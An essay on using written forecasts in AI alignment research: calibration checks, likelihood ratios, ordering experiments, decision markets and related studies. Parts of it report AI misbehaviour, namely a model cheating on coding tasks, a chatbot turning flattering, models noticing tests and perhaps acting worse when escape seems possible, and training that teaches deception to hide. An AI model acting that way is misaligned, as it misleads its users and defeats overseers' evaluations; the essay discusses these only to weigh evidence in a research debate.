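Groups in the repliCATS workshops took just under 30 minutes per finding. For four people, a language model and an organizer, a rough estimate in working hours is:

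| Task | Survey | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Write the question and briefing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Forecast | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Settle and check | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **2.2** | **5.5** |

A team that runs surveys for 25 experiments a year and group discussions for five more would spend about 80 hours a year on them, or two working weeks for one person. The first few questions will take longer to write than later ones, which can reuse most of the wording. The control runs and extra seeds also use computing time, but the team would need most of them anyway to interpret its results.

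This process is too much for an experiment that takes an afternoon. Debugging runs, quick pilots and open-ended exploration should be exempt. Exploration, such as the work that led to emergent misalignment, often has no question to forecast. A researcher can still write down a private guess in half a minute.

The exemption for exploratory runs needs two conditions. Researchers have to label a run as exploratory before they see the result, or they will relabel disappointing experiments as exploratory afterwards. Once exploration turns up something the team wants to claim or act on, the team should collect forecasts for the follow-up experiment that tests it.

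## How to use a forecasting record to find overconfidence in a favoured hypothesis

A researcher's favoured hypothesis is the claim that her research agenda depends on and that she hopes to confirm. A group can check whether she is overconfident in it by comparing how often she expected supportive results with how often she got them. This takes more forecasts than most people would guess, and a gap could come from general optimism about experiments rather than attachment to the hypothesis.

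### Stated success against realised success

The group should code every question so that "yes" is the result that supports the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher gives 90% to ten supportive results, of which seven happen, and 10% to another ten, of which three happen. Her probabilities are too extreme. But she expected ten supportive results in total, nine from the first set and one from the second, and she got ten, so her forecasts aren't biased towards her hypothesis.

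Now suppose she says 80% every time. A well-calibrated forecaster would have a 12% chance of 6 or fewer successes in 10 forecasts, a 3% chance of 12 or fewer in 20, and about a 1% chance of 18 or fewer in 30. A 60% success rate is therefore unremarkable after 10 forecasts but hard to explain by luck after 20.

The number of forecasts a group needs depends mostly on the size of the gap. The table assumes a test that wrongly flags a well-calibrated researcher at most 5% of the time and catches an overconfident one 80% of the time.

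| Actual success rate when she says 80% | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 17 |
| 60% | about 35 |
| 70% | about 120 |

Someone who runs ten experiments a year would need 12 years to detect a gap of 10 points. A group that runs this test on ten well-calibrated researchers also has up to a 40% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them.

Real forecasts vary from question to question, so the group needs a slightly more general calculation. It adds up the probabilities to get the expected number of successes, and works out how far luck would typically move that number:

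standard deviation = √ Σ probability × (1 − probability)

Suppose a researcher makes 20 forecasts, five each at 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. She should expect 15 successes, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If she gets only 11, she is about two standard deviations short. A calibrated forecaster would get 11 or fewer about 3% of the time.

### Why twenty experiments may count as four

These calculations treat the results of different experiments as independent. But experiments within one agenda usually share a base model, a judge and a method of building training data, and they often rest on the same assumption, so they fail together if it is wrong.

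In an extreme case, the researcher with the honesty method thinks its central idea has an 80% chance of being right, and all twenty of her planned experiments will succeed if it is right and fail if it is wrong. She is right to give each experiment an 80% chance of success. Yet one time in five she will get no successes, and the simple calculation would treat that as overwhelming evidence of overconfidence.

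When the outcomes are only partly correlated, a standard formula gives the number of independent experiments that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With 20 experiments and a correlation of 0.2 between any two of them, the effective number is about 4. For forecasts of 80%, luck would then typically move the success rate by 20 percentage points instead of 9, so 12 successes in 20 would not be unusual. With a correlation of 0.05, the effective number is about 10. Few groups will know the correlation, so it makes sense to check whether the conclusion holds for both values.

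The problem is worst when she writes all twenty forecasts on the same day. If she forecasts each experiment after seeing the earlier results, she can learn from them. In the extreme case, one failure should take her from 80% to almost zero. A calibrated forecaster who updates this way makes errors that are uncorrelated over time, so the simple calculation works. If she still says 80% after five failures in a row, she can't blame the shared assumption, because she could have lowered her confidence in it after each failure.

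Spreading the forecasts across topics also increases the effective number of experiments. Twenty experiments, five from each of four unrelated agendas, have an effective number of about 11 if the correlation within each agenda is 0.2. But those experiments would measure her forecasting in general, and the group wants to know about one hypothesis.

### Separating attachment from general optimism

A large gap on a researcher's own experiments could just be ordinary optimism. Benjamin and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they asked investigators only about their own trials.

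In an invented example, a researcher has forecast the results of 20 experiments that test her own hypothesis and 20 that test other people's. Two colleagues with no stake in any of these experiments have also forecast all 40.

| Hypothesis tested | Her average forecast | Colleagues' average forecast | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 75% | 55% | 45% |
| Other people's | 60% | 60% | 50% |

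She was 10 points too optimistic about other people's experiments and 30 points too optimistic about her own. The extra 20 points are an estimate of how much her attachment raised her forecasts. The colleagues were 10 points too optimistic about both sets, which helps to rule out that her experiments went unusually badly by chance. If they had also given her experiments 75%, she would have been no more overconfident than a neutral reader of the same proposals.

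Even this record isn't conclusive. The margin of error on the extra 20 points is about 31 points, because each success rate comes from only 20 experiments. The group would need about 100 experiments of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference.

Comparing her with her colleagues on the same experiments requires fewer experiments, because they all face the same run of luck. If she had given her average forecast every time and her colleagues had given theirs, her Brier score on her own experiments would be 0.34 and theirs would be 0.26. That difference of 0.08 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the 20 experiments the group already has are nearly enough to tell whether her forecasts are worse.

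A small group can get an answer sooner by pooling its members' forecasting records. Six researchers with 20 experiments each would have 120 tests of their own hypotheses. That is enough to find out whether people in the group tend to overrate their own hypotheses, but not to identify which of them do.

A researcher may seem attached to her hypothesis because she happened to test the idea she overrated most, rather than because of wishful thinking. In either case, the group should rely less on her forecasts about her own hypothesis, even if she sounds surer than her colleagues.

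### Comparing two rival hypotheses

A success rate lower than the forecaster predicted shows that the forecaster was too hopeful. To work out how far the results should shift belief from one hypothesis to another, the group also needs to know how probable those results were under each hypothesis.

Suppose hypotheses A and B lead to different forecasts for three experiments, and the results are yes, no and yes.

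| Result | Forecast of "yes" under A | Forecast of "yes" under B | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90% | 50% | 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 |
| No | 80% | 50% | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Yes | 70% | 50% | 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result was under A than under B. Multiplying the three together gives the overall evidence:

1.8 × 0.4 × 1.4 ≈ 1.0

Someone who thought A and B equally likely before the experiments should still think so. A's supporter was on the right side twice out of three times, while B's supporter never committed to anything, but one confident miss cancelled the two hits. If A's forecast for the second experiment had been 60%, its miss would have cost less and the product would have been 2.0. If all three results had been "yes", the product would have been 4.0. (The log score contains the same information. The difference between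 two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of this product.)

The multiplication is valid only if each forecast takes the earlier results into account. If the second and third experiments are near copies of the first, both supporters should be almost certain of the answers after seeing the first result. The ratios for those two experiments will then be close to 1, and the three experiments together will count as little more than one.

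The forecasts also have to come from the hypotheses, and a researcher's own forecast usually mixes several. Suppose she is 70% sure of her hypothesis. She thinks a supportive result has a 90% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Her forecast should be:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

The likelihood ratio for a "yes" is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3, which can't be calculated from the 72% alone. A group should therefore ask her for both conditional probabilities. If they are nearly equal, the experiment doesn't test her hypothesis.

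The same answers determine how much she should believe her hypothesis after the experiment. A "yes" should raise her confidence from 70% to about 88%, and a "no" should lower it to 25%. If the result is "no" and she still puts her hypothesis at 65%, either she didn't mean her earlier answers or she is protecting the hypothesis. This check can work after one experiment, whereas a calibration test needs dozens. She may have a good reason for staying at 65%, such as a bug in the code, but her group should notice if she finds bugs only after disappointing results.

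### Whether near-term experiments can test views about alignment

Likelihood ratios help only when the rival hypotheses lead to different forecasts. Some of the largest disagreements in alignment are about systems far more capable than today's, and people dispute whether any current experiment bears on them.

In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a discussion on a forum where many alignment researchers write, TurnTrout, who collected the maze forecasts, complains that many established ideas in alignment make no testable predictions until AI has begun to take off, and that their supporters rarely bet. On this view, a theory that gives high probability to what happens should gain credibility over one that spreads its probability widely. Another commenter, habryka, replies that both theories probably make the same short-term predictions. habryka expects AI "to look pretty great until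 it explodes", so good behaviour today favours neither side.

The arithmetic in both arguments is correct. If both sides give 90% to "the next model will follow ordinary instructions well", the ratio of their probabilities is 1 whatever happens. If one side gives 60% to one of ten possible outcomes and the other gives 10% to each, the ratio is 6 in the first side's favour when that outcome happens.

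The two disagree about which case they are in. habryka does not claim that anything could happen before the disaster, so the charge of spreading probability widely only partly applies. But TurnTrout also says that the same model of AI guides both everyday research and beliefs about risk, and that it makes many detailed predictions. If those predictions beat habryka's on the same questions, TurnTrout's view should gain credence. Only written forecasts on shared questions could show this, and habryka offered to look for some. habryka also conceded that if people are still alive in 20 to 30 years, this will count against the pessimistic view, but that evidence would come too late to help anyone choose experiments.

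Much of the thread is about what older theories implied. TurnTrout argues that if giving a machine complex human goals were really so laborious and fragile, GPT-4 should have been very hard to turn into a helpful assistant. Another commenter imagines a robot that cleans a room as its owner intends and breaks nothing. The commenter says that people in 2019 would have counted that as solving a substantial part of the problem, but many would now say they never thought it was the hard part. Others remember people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complaining at the time that such work missed the hard part.

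Suppose the older theory's supporters would have given a 40% chance to a model like GPT-4 being helpful after fairly simple training, and their critics 80%. GPT-4's helpfulness would then shift the odds towards the critics' theory by a factor of 2. If the supporters were worried only about superhuman systems, they would have said 80% too, and the odds would not change. Without a probability written down in 2019, neither side can show which figure the supporters would have given.

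*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors have a stake in this, since they are answering critics who say their work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory of deep learning with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely or never catch them doing.

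It is hard to argue both that the theory is untestable and that the lack of plots today counts against it. The lack of plots counts against the theory only if the theory predicts plots today, and people can test that prediction.

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that current models probably know when someone is testing them, and that a model with no way to escape or take over may not try. If so, we should expect to see no plots whether or not the models have dangerous goals, and the ratio is close to 1. That is a good answer about plots to kill everyone, but it also implies that models should behave worse when they believe the situation is real and they have a chance of succeeding. Researchers can set up such situations and forecast the difference, although the test won't work if the model recognizes the setup.

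The two sides also interpret the same incidents differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list six, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They consider these what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all six. S.K. points to GPT-4o's obsession with spirals as a drive that people struggle to explain.

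None of these readings deserves much credit, because everyone was explaining incidents that had already happened. The two sides could instead each forecast how many of the next 20 incidents will resemble ordinary human misconduct, and raters who don't know about the dispute could then judge how many do.

Yudkowsky has himself sometimes treated near-term results as evidence. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he counts one result as some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it. Ngo then asks whether Yudkowsky made any advance predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky recalls none in particular and says his model isn't supposed to predict those abilities.

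In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, Yudkowsky calls one result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view. He says another result, an AI system called EfficientZero, would falsify that view as applied to modern AI if the reports about it were true. These comments are about progress in AI capabilities, so they don't show that he thinks current experiments can test alignment. A result that counts against Christiano's view supports Yudkowsky's only if it was more likely under Yudkowsky's view. Someone who makes no forecasts can't gain or lose points for accuracy.

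One commenter in the LessWrong thread holds a view of AI risk that yields no early predictions, and grants that this is a problem. But the commenter compares demands for immediate bets to challenges that people are set up to lose if they accept and that make them look bad if they refuse. Such demands would be unfair if refusing counted against people. A forecasting scheme can avoid this by letting people answer "the same as you" without penalty, which also shows the group that the experiment won't distinguish between the two views.

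Even when the forecasts differ, a near-term experiment usually tests one mechanism within a larger view. Suppose the larger view is that current training methods will fail on superhuman systems, and the mechanism is that training models to look honest teaches them to hide their deception. If a result has an 80% chance of occurring when the mechanism is real and a 20% chance when it isn't, seeing that result favours the mechanism by a factor of 4.

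Someone might think the mechanism has a 60% chance of being real if the larger claim is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. The probability of the result is then:

If the larger claim is true: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

If the larger claim is false: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

The result favours the larger claim by a factor of only 1.27. A person who was at 50% should move to 56%.

How far to move depends on the 60% and the 40%, and the two sides disagree about those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs that could, and think any solution has to work the first time after that break. Someone who agrees might put the two numbers close together, because results from weak systems would be little evidence about strong ones. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through many intermediate stages, which would make early results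 better evidence. A research group can run an experiment without settling this disagreement. If it asks each person for the two numbers first, it will know how much the result should matter to each of them.

### How a record can mislead

People who know their forecasts will be reviewed may try to make their record look better, and the simplest way is to add easy questions. Suppose a researcher has a Brier score of 0.28 on ten difficult questions, then adds 30 easy ones, giving 98% to events that all happen. Her average score falls to 0.07, and a 20-point gap between her confidence and her accuracy on the difficult questions shrinks to about 4 points overall. Comparing her with colleagues on the same questions removes the advantage, because they get the easy ones right too. The group can also restrict the record to questions tied to a decision and have someone else choose them.

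A researcher who has been embarrassed by her optimism may write down 40% when she believes 70%. If the experiment works, the result then looks more impressive. When her private belief is accurate, understating it raises her expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30, so a group that scores forecasts properly already penalizes this. A group that looks only for excess optimism will miss the understatement, so it should check for gaps between forecasts and results in both directions. The forecast in her log should also match the one she gives when she asks for computing time.

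Abandoned studies can make an overconfident forecaster look well calibrated. Suppose she gives each of 20 experiments an 80% chance of success, and 12 would succeed if she finished them all. She drops five of the eight failures when the early results look bad. The log then contains 12 successes in 15 experiments, which matches her 80% forecast. If the group keeps the dropped studies in the log, it can calculate the success rate twice, counting them all first as failures and then as successes. Here the two rates are 60% and 85%, a range too wide to rule out overconfidence. If dropped studies are common, the group can ask for a separate forecast of whether each study will finish.

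A researcher may also keep collecting results until her forecast comes true. Suppose random variation gives each training run a 30% chance of meeting the threshold. If she runs it three times and reports the best result, her chance of meeting the threshold rises to 66%, and a forecast of 70% will look well calibrated even though the method usually fails. Repeated testing has a similar effect. If a treatment does nothing and she tests for an effect after each of five equal batches of data, stopping at the first significant result, her chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The forecasting question should therefore specify the number of runs, the amount of data and how to combine the runs, and the first analysis that follows those rules should resolve it.

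Managers can also distort the record by treating a surprising result as the researcher's failure. A calibrated person who says 80% ten times has an 89% chance of at least one miss. If each miss counts against her, she will learn to choose safe experiments, and the group will run fewer of the ones that could change its mind. When a result happens that everyone gave a 10% chance, the group learns something about the field but very little about any one researcher. It is better to show each person their own record privately, keep it out of performance reviews, and wait for a pattern over dozens of forecasts before judging anyone.

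## How to use forecasts to decide which experiments to run

To choose between experiments, a team needs to know how likely each one is to succeed, how much time and money it would take, and what the team would do with the result. An experiment that will probably fail may still be the best use of a week, since the team may learn nothing from one that is almost certain to succeed.

### What a pilot is worth

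Suppose a project takes 3 units of a team's time. If its idea works, the result is worth 10 units of that time, and otherwise it is worth nothing. The team can first run a pilot that takes 0.5 units and shows for certain whether the idea works.

If the idea has a 30% chance of working, starting the project straight away has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 3 = 0, so the team might as well do nothing. If it runs the pilot first, it pays for the project only when the idea works:

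0.3 × (10 − 3) − 0.5 = 1.6

Before subtracting the pilot's cost, the gain is 2.1, which is the pilot's value of information.

| Chance the idea works | Start the project now | Run the pilot first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.5 | −0.15 | Drop the idea |
| 30% | 0 | 1.6 | Run the pilot |
| 90% | 6 | 5.8 | Start the project |

The pilot is the best choice whenever the chance is between about 7% and 83%, so the team doesn't need a precise forecast. If the team forecasts 40% and the true chance is 60%, it will still run the pilot and lose nothing by the error.

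Errors that cross one of those limits cause large losses. Suppose the team says 90% when the truth is 30%. It skips the pilot and expects to gain 6, but its real expected gain is 0. With a pilot, it would have been 1.6. Over ten such projects, the team would typically spend 30 and earn 30 from three successes. With pilots, it would earn the same 30 but spend only 5 on the pilots and 9 on the three good projects, for a net gain of 16. Errors this large are plausible, given how many of the clinical trial investigators were at least 90% sure of a positive result.

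A team that makes the opposite mistake, running the pilot when the true chance is 90%, loses only 0.2, so a team that doubts its own forecasts should usually run the pilot. If fewer than 83% of the forecasts it previously made with 90% confidence came true, it should run the pilot even when it feels 90% sure.

Few real pilots are decisive. Suppose this one gives a positive result for 80% of the ideas that work and 20% of those that don't. If the idea has a 30% chance of working, the expected value falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. At 90%, the pilot is useless because the idea would still have a 69% chance of working after a negative result, so the team would go ahead either way. To calculate this, the team needs to forecast how likely a positive result is if the idea works and how likely it is if the idea doesn't.

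### Which step to do first

Many projects have several steps that must all succeed. If the team can do them in any order, it should start with the step that has the most chance of failure per unit of time:

(1 − p) / t

Suppose a project needs a new dataset and a new way to read a model's internal activity. The dataset takes 2 weeks and has a 90% chance of being good enough. The reading method takes 1 week and has a 50% chance of working. Dividing each step's chance of failure by the number of weeks it takes gives 0.05 for the dataset and 0.5 for the reading method, so the team should start with the reading method.

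Dataset first: 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 expected weeks

Reading method first: 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 expected weeks

The project has a 45% chance of success in either order, but if the team starts with the reading method, it usually wastes less work when the project fails.

The rule follows from comparing two neighbouring steps, A and B. Doing A first takes t_A + p_A × t_B on average, and doing B first takes t_B + p_B × t_A. The first total is smaller if A's chance of failure per unit of time is higher than B's, so A should go first in that case. In a longer project, swapping two neighbours doesn't affect the time spent on earlier steps or the chance of reaching later ones, so the team can keep swapping neighbours until the whole list is in order.

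According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), Mitten, Boothroyd and Kadane each found this rule independently in the 1960s. *Optimal Bureaucracy* (2023), a blog post about software, derives it again for a process that starts over after every failure. Its example has three automatic checks on new code:

| Check | Minutes | Chance of passing | Chance of failure per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
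| Formatting | 10 | 90% | 0.010 |
| Unit tests | 25 | 95% | 0.002 |
| Code-quality scan | 5 | 95% | 0.010 |

The company ran the scan last, but should have run it before the unit tests. If the scan has just failed and the programmer has tried to fix the problem, the scan may have only a 50% to 75% chance of passing, so it should go first. Likewise, a research team that has just repaired its judge should test the judge before anything else.

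A similar rule applies when a team has several possible methods and needs only one to work. The team should start with the method that has the highest chance of success per unit of time, p / t (Ünlüyurt, 2025, *Sequential testing problem*, a review of this field). If the two steps above were alternative methods, p / t would be 0.45 for the 2-week method and 0.5 for the 1-week method. The team should still start with the 1-week method, but doing so would save only 0.1 weeks on average.

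Both rules assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is computationally hard when they don't. A team with a small project can still compare every order, because four steps have only 24. For each order, the team should use the chance that each step succeeds given that the earlier ones did.

Sometimes one step has to come before another. Suppose the honesty team needs a judge that agrees with people, a drop in deception in a small model, and a stable training run on a large model.

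| Step | Weeks | Chance of success | Chance of failure per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Judge | 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 |
| Large model | 4 | 85% | 0.04 |

Under the rule, the team would start with the small model, and the expected time would be 2.85 weeks. But the team can't measure deception in the small model without a working judge, so it has to start with the judge. That raises the expected time only to 2.9 weeks. Starting with the large model would raise it to about 5.1 weeks.

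The formula also assumes that the team learns whether a step has failed only when it finishes the step. If failure is equally likely to show up at any point in the remaining work, and the team stops as soon as it does, the right measure is −ln(p) / t, which favours long, risky steps more strongly. For example, the original formula ranks a 1-week step with an 85% chance of success above a 10-week step with a 10% chance, by 0.15 to 0.09. The second measure ranks the 10-week step higher, by 0.23 to 0.16, because the team will probably be able to abandon it after a few weeks.

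Overconfidence can lead a team to run the steps in the wrong order. If the researcher who invented the reading method gives it a 96% chance of working instead of 50%, its apparent chance of failure falls to 0.04 per week. The team will then build the dataset first and spend an average of 2.9 weeks instead of 2.0.

### What researchers' preferences can tell a team

Most teams choose experiments by discussing which proposals seem best. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of judgement about AI safety research, measured how often experienced researchers agree on which seem best.

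Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The proposals came in sets of three that answered the same question. Four researchers independently scored the proposals in each set from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair.

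| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, and only the confident preferences after discussion agreed clearly more often than the 50% expected by chance. They agreed 68% of the time, with a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points because there were only 65 such comparisons out of 353. When the confident researcher's scores also differed by two points or more, agreement rose to 83%, but on only 19 comparisons.

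These figures describe preferences, and nobody ran the proposals to see which would have worked. Researchers could all agree and still be wrong, for example because they all favor the same fashionable kind of method. When Wen and colleagues tested whether researchers could pick the idea that had won, the researchers' majority vote did no better than a coin toss.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had a strong, confident preference. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. A model that scored 77% could save a team some time in meetings, but it would be predicting researchers' preferences rather than experimental results.

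The reasons for disagreement are more useful to a team that wants to choose experiments better. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to attribute 23% of disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. They attributed another 21% to different weights on importance, novelty and ease, and 17% to somebody misreading the proposal.

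A single score from 1 to 5 combines how likely a proposal is to succeed with how much success would matter. One researcher might give a proposal 2 because she thinks it will fail, and another might give it 2 because he thinks success wouldn't matter. They would need different evidence to change their minds. A team should therefore ask for the chance of each result separately from how much that result would be worth. Running the experiment can settle a disagreement about the chance, but the team has to settle a disagreement about worth by deciding what it wants.

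### What goes wrong when forecasts choose the experiments

A team that uses forecasts to choose its experiments doesn't learn how the rejected ones would have turned out. Suppose its members give a certain type of idea a 5% chance of working when the true chance is 30%. With the numbers in the pilot example, they will drop every idea of that type and lose 1.6 each time. Their forecasting record won't show the error, because they never test these ideas.

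Forecasters can also gain by steering which experiment gets run. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) repeats an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm. In a version adapted to experiments, a team will run whichever of two experiments has the higher forecast chance of success in a market. The market forecast is 80% for experiment A and 30% for experiment B. A trader agrees about A but thinks B's chance is 75%.

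If she honestly moves B's price to 75%, the team will still run A. Nobody will ever find out whether she was right about B, so she earns nothing. If she moves it to 81%, the team will run B. Suppose the market pays traders for improving the Brier score. She then expects to earn:

(0.75 − 0.30)² − (0.81 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.20

In a market where the team always runs the top-priced experiment, a trader can profit by exaggerating her forecast for the experiment she believes is worse, so that the team runs it. Later traders who share her beliefs have no reason to correct the price, because they would earn nothing by switching the choice back to the better experiment. Othman and Sandholm showed that every scoring rule has this weakness in such a market.

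The team can fix this by giving every experiment some chance of running, then dividing the score on the one it runs by the probability it gave that experiment. If A has a 90% chance of running and B has a 10% chance, a score on B is multiplied by ten. Because B runs only a tenth of the time, the forecast for B counts as much on average as it would if the team always ran both. A forecaster can still change which experiment is likely to run, but this no longer changes her expected score.

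Chen and Kash proved that if every option has some chance of being chosen, there is a scoring rule under which honesty is always a single forecaster's best strategy. They left open whether this could work for a market with many forecasters, and showed that randomness alone isn't enough. In one badly designed scheme, a trader who agrees with market prices of 80% and 70% does best by moving both to 75%, which destroys the information the team needs. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes later work in which a random choice does make honesty the best strategy for traders, as long as each considers only the immediate payoff from her trade. Even with a random choice, the team can give most of the probability to the most promising options.

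One drawback is that the team will sometimes run an experiment it expects to be worse than its best idea. If the best idea should cut deception by 5 percentage points and the alternatives by 3 on average, running an alternative 10% of the time lowers the expected reduction by 0.2 points per experiment. The scores also become noisier, because one experiment that was unlikely to be chosen can count as much as ten ordinary ones.

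*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests a way to avoid running worse options. Forecasters predict something the decision-maker will observe whichever option it chooses, and are scored only on that prediction. For example, a team could test all ten of its ideas on a small model and score forecasts of those results. It could then always run the most promising idea on a large model. However, someone who forecasts small-model results well may not do the same for large models.

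This theory assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. A researcher who wants the team to run her method may skew her forecast to get it chosen, even if her score suffers. When choosing between members' ideas, the team should therefore rely mainly on forecasts from people with no stake in the choice.

A small team can do most of this without a market. If it has ten ideas and time for four, it can run the three most promising and draw the fourth at random from the other seven. Each of those seven has a one in seven chance of being run, so the team counts the result seven times when it scores its forecasts. After 20 rounds, the team will have tested 20 ideas it would otherwise have rejected. If it gave each of them a 20% chance of working, it should expect about four to work. If ten do, it has been rejecting good ideas.

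### A market that chose which studies to repeat

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) used forecasts to choose which experiments to replicate. It started with 41 social science experiments run on Mechanical Turk and published in *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018. In a survey, 162 social scientists estimated the probability that each finding would replicate. They then traded on the same outcomes for two weeks, each with tokens worth $50.

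The traders knew that Holzmeister and colleagues would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the remaining 17. The researchers increased the payoffs on the randomly drawn studies to make up for their smaller chance of selection.

| Studies | Average market price | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 87% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 12 lowest prices | 30% | 4 of 12 (33%) |
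| 2 drawn at random | Between the two | 0 of 2 |

The prices separated the two large groups well and were close to the actual success rates. But each group had only 12 studies, and skill is easier to see in studies with the highest and lowest prices than across all 41. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.51, below the 0.67 that Holzmeister and colleagues expected.

The study also had no comparison market without the random draws, so we can't tell whether the draws made traders more honest. The survey, which paid nothing for accuracy, did almost as well as the market. Its correlation with the outcomes was 0.48, and its Brier score was 0.20, compared with the market's 0.19. Holzmeister and colleagues conclude that a simple poll could be a practical alternative.

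They chose to repeat the findings with the highest and lowest prices because they wanted to test the market. They suggest that someone who wants to correct the literature could repeat only the findings with the lowest prices, and someone who wants the most information could repeat those priced near 50%. Choosing findings near 50% makes sense when wrongly accepting a finding is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. In the pilot example, the pilot was most valuable when the chance of success was 30%, where the project just broke even. If success had been worth 6 instead of 10, the pilot would have been most valuable at 50%.

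### Checking a random sample

Sometimes the main constraint is one person's limited time. In a small trial on an online forecasting platform, two crowds predicted what a trusted researcher would conclude about historical claims, such as whether Britain's laws before the Industrial Revolution favoured industry more than those of continental Europe. The researcher then investigated a random sample of the claims. Nobody knew in advance which claims she would check, so the forecasters had a reason to take all of them seriously. The forecasts didn't affect the selection, so nobody could gain by using them to influence which claims she checked.

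One crowd came from communities interested in forecasting. It predicted the researcher's conclusions well and provided a little over 70% as much value per unit of cost as she did. The other crowd, made up of paid online workers, was less accurate than her initial guesses, so its forecasts had negative value.

So even the better crowd was a worse use of money than paying the researcher to work more hours. It would be useful only if she had no more hours available. She had also read some of the forecasters' comments before reaching her conclusions, which may have made the crowd look more accurate than it was.

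A research lead with 100 proposals could use the same design. Colleagues would predict her rating of every proposal, and she would carefully review a random ten. But her ratings, like the TASTE preferences, are opinions, so to find out which proposals would work, the team would have to run a random sample of them.

### Asking what a result would change

Many alignment experiments are meant to help answer a larger question, such as how soon AI could speed up AI research. Before running one, a team can ask people who disagree about that question how each possible result would change their views.

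METR tried this in a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, roughly meaning that some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. They then estimated the probability again, assuming each of several hypothetical test results.

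| Imagined result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The imagined result cut the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. By contrast, both groups said they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day. Many of them already expected that to happen by 2027.

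A result that people already expect can't raise their estimates much. If a superforecaster gives the RE-Bench result a 90% chance, its occurrence can raise her 8% estimate to at most 0.08 / 0.9, or about 9%. She would learn much from the experiment only if the result did not occur. A team can use the same calculation to reject an experiment before designing it.

The month-long projects look like a better test, but the opposite result matters too. Suppose a superforecaster gives AI a 25% chance of winning on those projects. Her 8% and 18% then imply an estimate of about 5% if AI doesn't win:

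(0.08 − 0.25 × 0.18) / 0.75 ≈ 0.05

An expert who stays near 20% whatever the result would then be 15 points away from her, further than before the test. One result of an experiment may therefore bring two people's estimates closer together, while another pushes them further apart.

In the pilot, experts and superforecasters also disagreed about how AI progress would affect society. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as global energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they imagined progress becoming three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained. Someone who wants to settle this disagreement should study the effects of rapid AI progress on society, because measuring the speed of progress more accurately wouldn't resolve it.

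With only 18 participants, a few people could move these medians a lot. People may also misjudge how they would react to a result. In the Active Site survey, forecasters' answers about an imagined result were not very consistent with the risk estimates they had given before the trial. A team that asks these questions should ask them again after seeing the real result and compare the answers.

### Experiments that will probably fail

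Researchers may object that a team guided by forecasts will run safe, dull experiments. This is a good objection to ranking experiments by their chance of success. Suppose each of two experiments costs 1:

| Experiment | Chance of success | Payoff if it succeeds | Expected value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small improvement to a known method | 80% | 2 | 0.6 |
| New approach | 5% | 60 | 2.0 |

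A team that ranks experiments by chance of success will choose the small improvement, even though the new approach is worth more than three times as much on average.

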